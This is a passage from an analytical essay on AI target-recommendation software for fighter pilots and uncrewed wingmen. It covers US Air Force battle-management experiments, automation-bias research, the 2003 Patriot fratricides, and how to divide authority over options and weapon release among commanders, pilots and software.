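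The DASH 3 figures have a similar problem. Taking 90% off 19 minutes leaves 1.9 minutes, and getting below one minute would require a cut of about 95%. If "90% faster" meant 1.9 times the speed, the job would still take ten minutes. Ohlund may have used a different baseline for the percentage. The saving is large on most readings, but calculations using these figures should allow a wide range.

None of the six sources measures the time from detecting an object to sending an approved order. The MASH captain's account comes closest because it counts finished tasks. It also gives the smallest speed-up.

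### How fair was the comparison?

DASH 3 has the best result and the most caveats, many of which Ohlund gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. One is that the 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores, and the best crew may have done much better than 48%.

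The scenario was also deliberately hard for the people. Most had trained for air operations, but the organisers gave them an hour to solve problems involving several kinds of forces, under pressure to decide at once. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the real networks and data. The material was new to the software too, but people under stress forget parts of a 20-page briefing, which software can retain in full. The test is reasonable for a service that expects to fight alongside ships and satellites, but it is a poor guide to pairing fighters with enemy aircraft, which is much closer to what air battle managers normally do.

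The company with the best tool had standardised the briefing spreadsheets beforehand and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. The published time covers only generating the plans, so it presumably excludes this work. In DASH 2, some tools failed to recognise particular messages. A formation in flight would also have to deal with duplicate tracks and late reports, and nobody on board would have time to sort them out.

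The DASH 3 simulation didn't fully include weather, which had caused the error that Claude described in DASH 2. People announced weather effects, such as a closed airfield, by hand, so the cloud that defeats an infrared weapon may never have come up. If it didn't, the 97% is too high.

In DASH 1 and MASH, the order of the runs probably favored the software. The battle managers worked without it first, and by the second run they knew the simulator and the kind of problem better. The MASH captain had a week of practice between his two figures. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

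Other conditions held the software back. Its developers had about two weeks, and Claude expected a longer project to remove many of the mistakes. The gap in DASH 2 is also too large for these objections to explain. If people had been twice as fast and the software half as fast, the software would still have generated a batch of plans 30 times faster than people.

Outsiders can't put a margin of error on these figures because they come from press releases and interviews, which don't give the number of runs, the spread of the times or the criteria for a valid plan. Researchers collected data on the operators' workload in DASH 2, but the Department of War's summary includes no numbers from it.

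All the participants were battle managers at desks, and none was flying an aircraft. Ohlund said that no tool in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. The experiment timed only the generation of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps towards a plan that someone can carry out.

### The rest of the decision cycle

This example shows how speeding up one step affects the whole decision cycle. Only the times for generating plans come from DASH 2. The other times are invented, including the six seconds the reviewer spends on each plan.

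| Step | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 20 | 20 |
| Generating plans | 960 | 8 |
| Reviewing them | 18 (three plans) | 60 (ten plans) |
| Sending the order | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,008 | 98 |

Generating plans is 120 times faster, but the whole cycle is only about ten times faster. One reason is that sensing and sending take as long as before, which limits the total gain (Amdahl's law). The other is that review takes longer, because there are ten plans to read instead of three. With three plans, the new cycle would take 56 seconds and be 18 times faster than the old one.

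The pilot's review of the plans took 2% of the old cycle and takes 61% of the new one. Doubling the software's current speed would save four seconds, while showing three plans instead of ten would save 42 seconds. The next big saving therefore has to come from shortening the list or from the pilot reviewing it faster.

Six seconds is probably too short for a plan that someone else wrote. People who spend 16 minutes making three plans already know what each one assumes, but they have to discover the assumptions in a machine's plan. Longer reviews reduce the gain quickly:

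| Seconds per plan | Speed-up with ten plans | Speed-up with three plans | Review's share with ten plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10-fold | 18-fold | 61% |
| 15 | 5.5-fold | 12-fold | 80% |
| 60 | 1.8-fold | 5.4-fold | 94% |

A person who spends a minute reading each of the ten plans, which may be how long it takes to notice the cloud, is less than twice as fast as before. Someone would still need to read the plans if the software were better. If 97% of plans were valid and the errors were independent, about a quarter of ten-plan lists would still contain a bad plan. With 70% valid, nearly every list would.

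Software may save much less time in a cockpit, because a pilot doesn't need 16 minutes to divide two aircraft between two contacts. If the pilot can do it unaided in 15 seconds, and sensing and sending take as long as before, the cycle takes 45 seconds. If software instantly offers three options and the pilot spends six seconds on each, the cycle lengthens to 48 seconds. The choice may still be better, since the swap that sends A to Y and B to X is easy to miss. With four aircraft and six contacts, the pilot would need far longer unaided, so the list would probably save time.

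### When speed helps

A faster cycle makes the most difference when an opportunity lasts longer than the new cycle but not as long as the old one. In the first illustration, a formation with five minutes to act would be too late with the 1,008-second cycle but in time with the 98-second one. With an hour, it would be in time either way, though the faster cycle would leave time to change the plan. With one minute, it would be too late either way, even if software generated the ten plans instantly, because the rest of the cycle takes 90 seconds.

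The formation can also use some of the time saved to take more care. The software in the illustration saves 910 seconds. If the formation uses 300 of them to have B look more closely at Y, the cycle takes 398 seconds, which is still about two and a half times as fast as without the software.

Options expire while the pilot reads them. The swap in the earlier example lasted about 17 seconds. If sending the order takes ten seconds, the pilot has seven left to decide, enough to read one option at the assumed pace of six seconds each. Reading three takes 18 seconds, by which time the first option has expired. The software could generate seven more lists in the time it takes to read a list of ten options, but they would not help the pilot.

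A better rule would be to show only options that will stay valid for longer than the pilot needs to read the list and send the order, which is 28 seconds for three options. The swap would then not appear, and the pilot would see options that score slightly worse but stay valid long enough to use.

### Speed as a pressure

Air forces want a shorter decision cycle because they are competing against an opponent's cycle. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* makes the usual argument by comparing this to a race in which the side with the faster cycle can lap the slower one. If a formation acts again before the opponent has responded to its previous move, the opponent's response will be to a situation that has already changed.

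Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, made the same case in December 2026, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). He wants the Air Force's cycle to run at "light speed" compared with what is going on around it. He also tells his team that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt", meaning that going faster shouldn't become reckless.

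But the opponent can buy fast software too. Suppose both sides have a 98-second cycle, and one tells its pilots to read only the top option. Its review falls to six seconds and its cycle to 44, less than half the other side's. If the other side does the same, neither has an advantage, but both now check one plan instead of ten. Each side then has the same reason to cut the last six seconds of review.

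Skipping review can save time even if some plans fail. Suppose 30% of unreviewed plans fail, each failure is obvious at once, and the formation can try again. A cycle without review takes 38 seconds, so a successful plan takes an average of 38 ÷ 0.7, or about 54 seconds, compared with 98 seconds with review. A commander who considered only time would drop the review. The reason to keep it is that trying again can't undo some mistakes, such as B shooting down Y when Y is friendly.

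The pressure to shorten the cycle has limits because aircraft take time to arrive. If A needs four minutes to reach X, cutting the cycle from 98 seconds to 44 shortens the whole action by only 16%. A side can also cut the cycle to 56 seconds, without checking any plan less carefully, by showing three plans for six seconds each. This saves 42 of the 54 seconds that the one-option rule would save. A side is most tempted to save the other 12 seconds when a threat is already close enough for them to matter.

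The published DASH results compare people working with and without software, so they don't show what happens when two sides speed up in response to each other. The July 2026 event included work on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent chooses, and Ohlund said later experiments would continue that work.

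## Can a pilot judge the options in the time available?

Lieutenant General Cropsey called for a faster decision cycle, but in the same conference session he said that the mental workload was already overwhelming the Air Force's operators. Trevithick reports that Cropsey warned the service risks "drowning people in the data" once it has connected everything. Cropsey wants simpler displays. He gave the example of a phone, which is very complex inside but easy to use, and said that choosing what to shoot should be "largely intuitive" for the person in the fight.

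Intuitive decisions are fast because they involve little checking. That suits a clear contact like X but is dangerous for a doubtful one like Y. A pilot therefore needs time to direct the uncrewed aircraft and to question the software's advice about them.

### How many aircraft can one pilot direct?

Robotics researchers estimate this with fan-out, a measure that Olsen and Goodrich introduced in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It depends on the neglect time, which is how long an uncrewed aircraft can work acceptably without the pilot's attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the pilot needs to give it its next task. The usual formula is

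fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds, the pilot can deal with four other aircraft before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is five. If reading a menu of options for each aircraft raises the interaction time to 30 seconds, the fan-out falls to three.

Even three is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the pilot notices at once when an aircraft needs a new task. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time that vehicles spend waiting for their operator. In the paper's simulation, this reduced the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67%. The vehicles waited mainly because operators had lost track of the situation.

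The formula also assumes that the pilot is busy every second. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. These operators handled more missiles than the number of aircraft anyone expects a fighter pilot to handle, but they did not also have to fly an aircraft.

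The next table applies the 70% limit to the example and assumes, for illustration, that flying takes half of the pilot's time. An uncrewed aircraft that needs 15 seconds of attention and then works alone for 60 takes up 20% of the pilot's time, and one that needs 30 seconds before working alone for 60 takes up 33%.

| Share of time the pilot can give to uncrewed aircraft | Aircraft with 15-second interactions | Aircraft with 30-second interactions |
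|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 | 3 |
| 70%, to stay within the limit | 3 | 2 |
| 50%, because flying takes the rest | 2 | 1 |
| 20%, allowing for both | 1 | 0 |

Trevithick notes that proposed ratios range from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, and that the Air Force's current figure is unclear. Under the assumptions in the last row, a pilot could direct eight CCAs only if each could work alone for nearly ten minutes between 15-second interactions.

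Using a single menu for several aircraft helps a great deal. If the menu takes the pilot 30 seconds to read, the formation has to work alone for two minutes between menus to stay within the 20% limit, however many aircraft it has. But options for four aircraft take longer to read than options for two, and a slow decision delays all four.

Pilots' ratings of their own workload don't reliably show whether they are coping. In *Situational Awareness in the Tactical Air Environment* (1997), the proceedings of a US Navy symposium, Valerie Gawron describes a helicopter pilot who might rate the workload of hovering at 70 out of 100, and give the same rating to hovering while targeting a tank. While targeting, the pilot keeps the workload down by letting the helicopter drift a few feet. A fighter pilot could keep it down by checking the options less carefully, which an observer would not see.

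### What happens when the advice is wrong?

To study automation bias, researchers make some of a system's advice wrong on purpose and measure how often people follow it. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) describes the experiment most like choosing from a target list. Eighteen people, who weren't recruited as pilots, picked the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and chose a friendly unit to engage it. In some runs they had no help. In others, the software gave them either information about the units or one of three kinds of decision advice: a full list of possible pairings, a short list or a single recommendation. The software was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

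Reliable support made people significantly faster. In the 80% condition, however, wrong decision advice of any of the three kinds reduced their accuracy more than wrong information alone did. This included the full list of options, which, unlike a single recommendation, leaves the person a choice. In the 60% condition, wrong information and wrong decision advice both reduced accuracy.

People had more reason to trust the more reliable system, and each of its mistakes did more damage. Suppose people catch 70% of the errors of a system that is right 60% of the time, but only 50% of the errors of one that is right 80% of the time. If they never reject good advice, 12 of every 100 decisions are wrong with the first system and 10 with the second, so halving the software's errors removes only a sixth of the final mistakes.

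*Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (Cummings, 2004) reports a similar effect in missile retargeting. Operators had to redirect missiles already in flight to targets that had just appeared. When the software recommended the wrong missile, they made worse decisions than operators whose software left more of the comparison to them. Cummings argues that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has given them an answer, and that time pressure makes this worse.

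Crocoll and Coury (1990) distinguished the two kinds of help in *Status or Recommendation*. People in a simulated air defence task had to identify aircraft and decide what to do about them. Some received status information (the software's estimate of what an aircraft was), some a recommended action, and some both. Wrong advice did less harm to those who had only the status information. For Y, status information might be "probably hostile, one sensor", while a recommendation would be "B to Y".

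*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested the same distinction on 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can look alike from the cockpit but need nearly opposite responses, so the pilot has to work out quickly which it is. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that showed commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid. Performance fell most among pilots who had received commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

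The problem also affects trained professionals outside the cockpit. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation, but that imperfect automation made their performance significantly worse. Automation that missed conflicts seemed slightly more harmful than automation that raised false alarms, though the difference was marginal. This makes sense because a miss gives the controller nothing to check.

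These results favour showing a pilot the evidence about Y before recommending a pairing. However, the pilot needs more time to decide from status information, and the earlier table shows how little time there may be. The status information can also be wrong. If the software has counted A's report twice, the mistake remains even if the display leaves out the recommendation "B to Y".

### How close do these experiments come to a fighter cockpit?

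Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots, but the pilots were dealing with icing rather than an opponent and flying only one aircraft. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested the kind of option list considered here, but their participants worked at a desk. Recent experiments on people working with AI are closer to formations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but they still mostly use volunteers who are easy to recruit.

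*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more relevant studies. Sixty students and staff from a university, all of whom had played video games, each flew one aircraft in a two-dimensional game while rule-based software flew another. In four-minute rounds, they had to identify targets as neutral or hostile without losing either aircraft. They could let the software choose where to search, set its priorities or send it to a particular point. This resembles the job of a pilot with one CCA, except that the game has no combat manoeuvring and nobody's life depends on the result. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a flight simulator but paired the automated pilot with people who were not pilots.

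Results about "human-AI teams" in general may not apply to a pilot with two uncrewed jets. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers and sorts the teams into five types according to, for example, who leads and how the members depend on each other. In one study, a person and an AI system used facial recognition to decide who could enter a building. In another, two people and an AI system took reconnaissance photographs from the air. Both studies called this human-AI teaming, but Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one type of team carry over to another.

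Research on fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen contains more proposals than measurements. Stensrud and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compare ways for a pilot and a wingman to coordinate in *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (2024). They suggest combining plans agreed in advance with feedback during the flight, so that each side can predict what the other will do next. They illustrate this with a use case and leave experiments to later research. In *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024) propose a simulator study in which military pilots would rate how natural and comfortable an autonomous wingman's flying felt. Such ratings would help designers, but they would not measure whether pilots can tell when a wingman is about to attack the wrong aircraft.

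The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019) describes four weeks of simulator trials with two German Air Force fighter pilots each week. The trials tested adaptive assistance for the pilot and adjustable autonomy for the uncrewed aircraft. The university published the description during the trials, so it includes no results.

Few fighter pilots are available for experiments, so it is hard to measure how often they catch wrong advice. Suppose eight pilots each make 20 decisions, and one piece of advice in 20 is wrong. The experiment yields only eight chances to catch an error. If pilots catch four of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Adding more errors would narrow that range, but the pilots would soon learn not to trust the list, so the result would not show how often they catch errors when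 the advice is usually right. Researchers could instead run many more decisions per pilot, or use reservists and instructors as well, and then check the main result with a smaller group of frontline pilots.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units operating Patriot, a US ground-based air defence system, shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people on board. The official inquiries are the best field evidence of what can happen when people have very little time to judge whether a machine has classified a target correctly.

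On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from a mission. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars (*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The aircraft did not answer the coded radio query, probably because of a fault in its equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

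The board found several contributing causes. Patriot operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had trained mainly on generic threats rather than false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have corrected the classification. The board also thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

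On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command investigated and concluded that the system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the identification equipment had performed very poorly, even though training exercises had already revealed the weakness. It also found that people tended to assume that systems were sharing and matching their tracks when often they were not. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited defense against a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for the 2003 war, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

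The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles greatly affects how likely a classification is to be right, for the same reason that the starting probability did in the example with Y. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, and a missile is 1,000 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce the evidence the system has. The odds that the object is a missile are then only 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A crew that knows the system is very accurate but doesn't consider the ratio would believe the system when it classifies the object as a missile.

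Judging the options could be easier for a fighter pilot than for a Patriot crew in some ways and harder in others. A Patriot battery has to judge an approaching object from one place, while a formation can send B to look at Y from another direction and may be able to turn away to gain time. Patriot also classified objects mainly to defend against missiles, whereas a target list would include contacts that pose no immediate threat to the pilot, so there is less reason to accept their classification quickly. But watching the display was the Patriot crew's main job, while a fighter pilot would have to judge Y while flying, directing A and B, and listening to the radio.

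More recent accidents have similar causes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the Navy's investigation traced the mistake to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. A cruiser has a whole team to interpret its air picture, but the extra people evidently did not prevent the mistake.

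### Pilots also make mistakes without a list

People who favour target lists can fairly reply that pilots also misidentify aircraft without them. In April 1994, two US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them and mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds. They had no list of options that could have misled them, and a command aircraft was supposed to be tracking friendly traffic.

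People can also make mistakes when the computer's data is correct. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew believed it was descending towards them. Better software would not have helped much unless its display had made the crew notice the correct altitude.

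A target list is best judged by comparing pilots who have one with pilots who don't. Suppose a pilot working alone makes 100 decisions, 90 about clear contacts and 10 about doubtful ones, and gets 9 of the clear ones and 3 of the doubtful ones wrong. The software that produces the list gets 2 of the clear ones and 4 of the doubtful ones wrong. A pilot who always follows the list without checking it therefore makes 6 mistakes instead of 12.

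But mistakes about doubtful contacts have increased from 3 to 4, and these may be the ones in which somebody shoots down a friendly aircraft. If a mistake about a doubtful contact has a weight of 30, as in the earlier example, and a mistake about a clear one has a weight of 2, the weighted total rises from 108 to 124. Using the software for the clear contacts and the pilot's judgment for the doubtful ones would reduce it to 94. These numbers are invented, but they show why an average error rate, such as the one the Air Force published for DASH 1, isn't enough to judge whether a target list is safe. They also show why it would help if the software could flag its doubtful answers.

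### What helps a pilot check?

Good evidence supports showing pilots how uncertain an aid's advice is, at least in civil flying. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) returned to the icing problem in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others could also see its confidence level at each moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

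That second advantage would be much smaller in combat, because a pilot can't reverse a decision after a missile has hit a friendly aircraft. The displayed confidence also has to be right. If double counting turns 80% into 94%, a pilot who trusts the number will be more willing to attack Y than one who has seen no number. The Navy's 1997 symposium proceedings recommend giving each sensor source a confidence level based on its reliability, and keeping those levels visible after fusion would help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, an experiment on cockpit alerts about nearby traffic, calls for more research on whether showing likelihood helps even with these simpler warnings.

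There is weaker evidence that giving reasons helps people judge options. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. The participants were not pilots and did not have to answer within seconds, but there is little reason to expect a hurried pilot to be harder to persuade.

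The content of a reason probably matters a great deal. In interviews after Bowers and colleagues' game, 23 of the 60 participants said they valued knowing how the software made decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the two formulas behind its priorities too complex to use while playing. This supports giving each option a short reason that the pilot can check, as suggested earlier, instead of a formula.

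A "none of these" choice would let a pilot reject the whole list, but pilots won't necessarily use it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave airline pilots tools for planning a route around bad weather. Some saw a route the computer had suggested, while others had to explore the possibilities themselves. When the suggestion was poor, those who had seen it were more likely to choose a poor route, although they could have drawn a better one.

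There is little direct evidence on "none of these" buttons for target lists. To be useful, the button would have to trigger a next step, such as keeping A and B on their current tasks and producing a new list without Y, or offering to send B for a closer look. If pressing it leaves the pilot with a blank screen and two uncrewed aircraft waiting for orders, the pilot will have a strong reason to accept one of the options instead. The system should also default to "none of these" if the pilot does nothing, so that the end of a countdown never starts an attack.

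Another remedy is to delay the advice until the pilot has formed a view. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several versions of this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI system's, wait for its advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

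The delay is less practical in the air. In the earlier example, the pilot had only seven seconds to decide on the swap, so spending five of them thinking about the contacts would leave two to read the option. Delay is more practical if the software asks the pilot about Y while A and B are still on their way, before it has an engagement to recommend. Waiting can also improve the evidence, as the Tornado inquiry illustrates, whether or not it improves the person's judgment.

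Training with faulty advice avoids this conflict because it takes time on the ground instead of in the cockpit. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced a few of the software's failures in training later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly, though this did not fully prevent people from following wrong advice. The result is relevant to the Tornado board's finding that that crew's training hadn't concentrated on false alarms.

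Practice and written instruction may also have different effects. In the study by Bowers and colleagues, people who read a six-page document about the software adopted good strategies fastest, but their greater caution kept them from getting high scores. People who practised with the software took more risks and experimented more, but felt they understood it less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. For targeting, the caution might be an advantage, because a game score that rewards finding more targets is a poor measure of the value of leaving Y alone.

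A second crew member, as in China's J-20S, would reduce the workload but might not reduce automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation or miss a problem it hadn't reported. Training specifically on automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of problems they missed. A second person who reads the same display can easily make the same mistake, so it would be better for that person to look at the sensor reports while the pilot looks at the list.

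Of these remedies, training and a well-calibrated confidence display have the best support, but both still need testing with fighter pilots and target lists that contain deliberate errors. Neither gives the pilot more time, so if an option to engage Y will expire before the pilot can check it, the display should instead give the option of sending B for a closer look.

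## Who holds authority over the choice and the weapon?

A pilot may have time to check an option but no authority to act on it, because "the pilot decides" covers at least four powers, and an air force can give each of them to a different person. According to Trevithick, Lieutenant General Cropsey described gathering sensor data for "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions", as if one person made them all.

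| Power | In the example | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values and limits | Y is worth 6, and nothing less than 95% likely to be hostile may be engaged | The commander, or the battle manager for one sector |
| Choosing an option | A to Y, B to X | The pilot, the battle manager, or software under delegated limits |
| Releasing the weapon | B may fire at X | The commander, or a person the commander has authorised |
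| Calling it off | B turns back | Any of these people, or software when the evidence changes |

The commander normally sets the values and limits before take-off, and these settings can reverse the ranking, as the value of Y did earlier. If the commander leaves a number unset, the system uses a programmer's default, which unintentionally gives the programmer part of the commander's authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) states that subordinates cannot accept more risk than their commander allows. Under that principle, a pilot could raise the 95% limit during the flight but not lower it.

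Who chooses the targets has varied in recent tests. A battle manager in a jet paired aircraft with targets in the Iowa flights, and software may have done so in the Navy's test. People have still decided whether to release the weapon. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the official release on the Fury's first missile firing, states that this decision "remains exclusively with a human operator". The operator does not have to be a fighter pilot. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, though the Air Force's release doesn't confirm it.

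It makes sense to let more people call off an attack than start one, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong attack. But needless stops do harm too. Suppose three people can each stop an attack, and each catches half of the bad ones and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. If they judge independently, together they stop 87.5% of the bad attacks and about 14% of the good ones. But if all three look at the same mistaken track, the second and third may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

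### Rules of engagement as limits on the menu

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority about when, where and against whom its units may use force. Weapons release authority is a separate permission to fire. The rules may allow an attack on a target when nobody in the formation has that permission, and a pilot who has it must still follow the rules.

US and NATO air defence forces use three standard settings that show how such rules could shape a menu. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively recognised as friendly, so options against both X and Y could appear. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have recognised as hostile, so only options against X could appear. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order, so the software should propose no engagement, though it could still propose sending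 B to look at Y.

Software can easily enforce limits on place, time and the number of aircraft sent to a target. "Recognised as hostile" is harder to enforce because someone has to turn the commander's phrase into a number. If a programmer sets the threshold at 95%, the commander should know and approve that figure, since a 75% threshold would classify Y as hostile. Even a 95% threshold would do so if the software counted A's report three times. Other parts of the rules can't sensibly be turned into numbers. Whether an aircraft is showing hostile intent is a judgment about its behaviour, and pilots normally keep the right to defend themselves whatever the setting. The limits should therefore restrict what the software proposes but still let the pilot respond manually if Y attacks.

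Designers also have to decide whether to show the pilot options that the limits exclude. If these options disappear, the pilot can't tell whether a rule removed the swap or the software never found it. A line such as "options against Y removed: 80%, needs 95%" would explain why they are missing and show what B's closer look could achieve. It might also tempt the pilot to look for ways around the limit, but letting the pilot know about the limit seems better.

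Strict limits can shorten the list of target options to one. The U.S. Air Force warns commanders that authority permitting only one course of action reduces a subordinate's flexibility. A pilot with one permitted option still formally holds the power to choose, but can only accept or refuse it.

The menu should also show whose permission each option still needs. In the earlier example, the swap lasted about 17 seconds, and sending the order took ten. If the pilot has to ask a battle manager for permission and the answer takes 20 seconds, the option will expire before the answer arrives. The software should then leave the option out, or ask for permission before showing it.

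### Two pilots, one target

Suppose a second pilot, directing uncrewed aircraft C, also has X at the top of the list. C has the same success probabilities as A, 0.8 against X and 0.7 against Y. Both pilots accept their top option within the same second, before either display shows the other's choice. A and C both go to X, B holds, and the expected value left is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 6 = 6.4. If the pilots had divided the targets between A and C, it would have been 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8.

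The simplest remedy is to let the first pilot who accepts X claim it, which reserves it for that pilot and marks it as taken on other menus. The claim needs an expiry time, or a pilot who changes plans without cancelling could block X for everyone else. The system also needs a rule for near-simultaneous claims, such as giving the target to the earlier timestamp. Claims don't work when the link between the pilots is down, so the battle manager should assign each pilot an area beforehand as a fallback.

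The auction described earlier resolves such conflicts between aircraft, but if it takes X away from A after a pilot has approved "A to X", the software has cancelled an approved attack. That may be a good outcome, but the software should have that power only if someone deliberately gave it, and the pilot needs to know that the attack was cancelled.

A claim can also mislead the second pilot. If the first pilot claims Y, the second may take that as confirmation that Y is hostile, although both are relying on A's single report. This is the same double-counting problem, except that the report is counted again through a pilot's decision instead of a repeated track. Marking Y as "claimed, identity still 80%" would help.

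### Two rankings of the same options

The battle manager and the pilot can see different rankings even if their software has no faults. Suppose both systems give Y a value of 6. The battle manager's system still puts the probability that Y is hostile at 80%, but the pilot's aircraft has just received evidence that lowers it to 70%. In the earlier calculation that ignored the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft, the ranking flipped at about 76%. The battle manager's list therefore puts the swap first, and the pilot's list puts "both to X" first.

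To settle this, the two people need to see which input to their rankings differs. If they disagree about a fact, the one with newer or better evidence should prevail. That might be the battle manager, who could have a flight plan showing that Y is friendly. If they disagree about how much Y matters, the person the commander made responsible for that value should prevail, even if the other has better sensors.

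There may be no time to discuss a disagreement over targets, so the commander has to say beforehand whose choice stands. A reasonable default is for the battle manager's allocation to stand, except that nobody engages a contact while either system's confidence in its identity is below the limit, even though this will sometimes let a hostile aircraft escape.

Authority depends on the type of action as well as on rank. Colonel Ohlund explains in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) that Air Force battle managers prepare space and cyber options for commanders but have no authority to carry them out. The top option on a battle manager's list could therefore be one that neither the battle manager nor the pilot may order.

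### Passing control of B to someone else

Control of an uncrewed aircraft may change hands during a mission. In *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (Penney, 2022), Tim Grayson, then an adviser to the Secretary of the Air Force, describes a CCA that one organisation launches and initially operates before control passes to a different aircraft later in the fight. Penney also discusses "untethered" CCAs, which support a group of aircraft instead of one flight leader, so it may not be obvious who is in charge of them even at the start.

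Handing B from one pilot to another raises the two generals problem from computer science. The first pilot sends an offer and the second sends back an acceptance. The second can't be sure the acceptance arrived, so the first confirms it, but then the first can't be sure the confirmation arrived. If any message may be lost, no number of confirmations can make both pilots certain of the handover.

The practical solution is to keep the record of who controls the uncrewed aircraft, B, on B itself. B accepts orders from one named controller at a time, changes the name only after receiving messages from both pilots, and reports the name to everyone within radio reach. During a handover, each pilot may think for a few seconds that the other is in control. This is safer than both giving orders, provided B starts no new action in the meantime.

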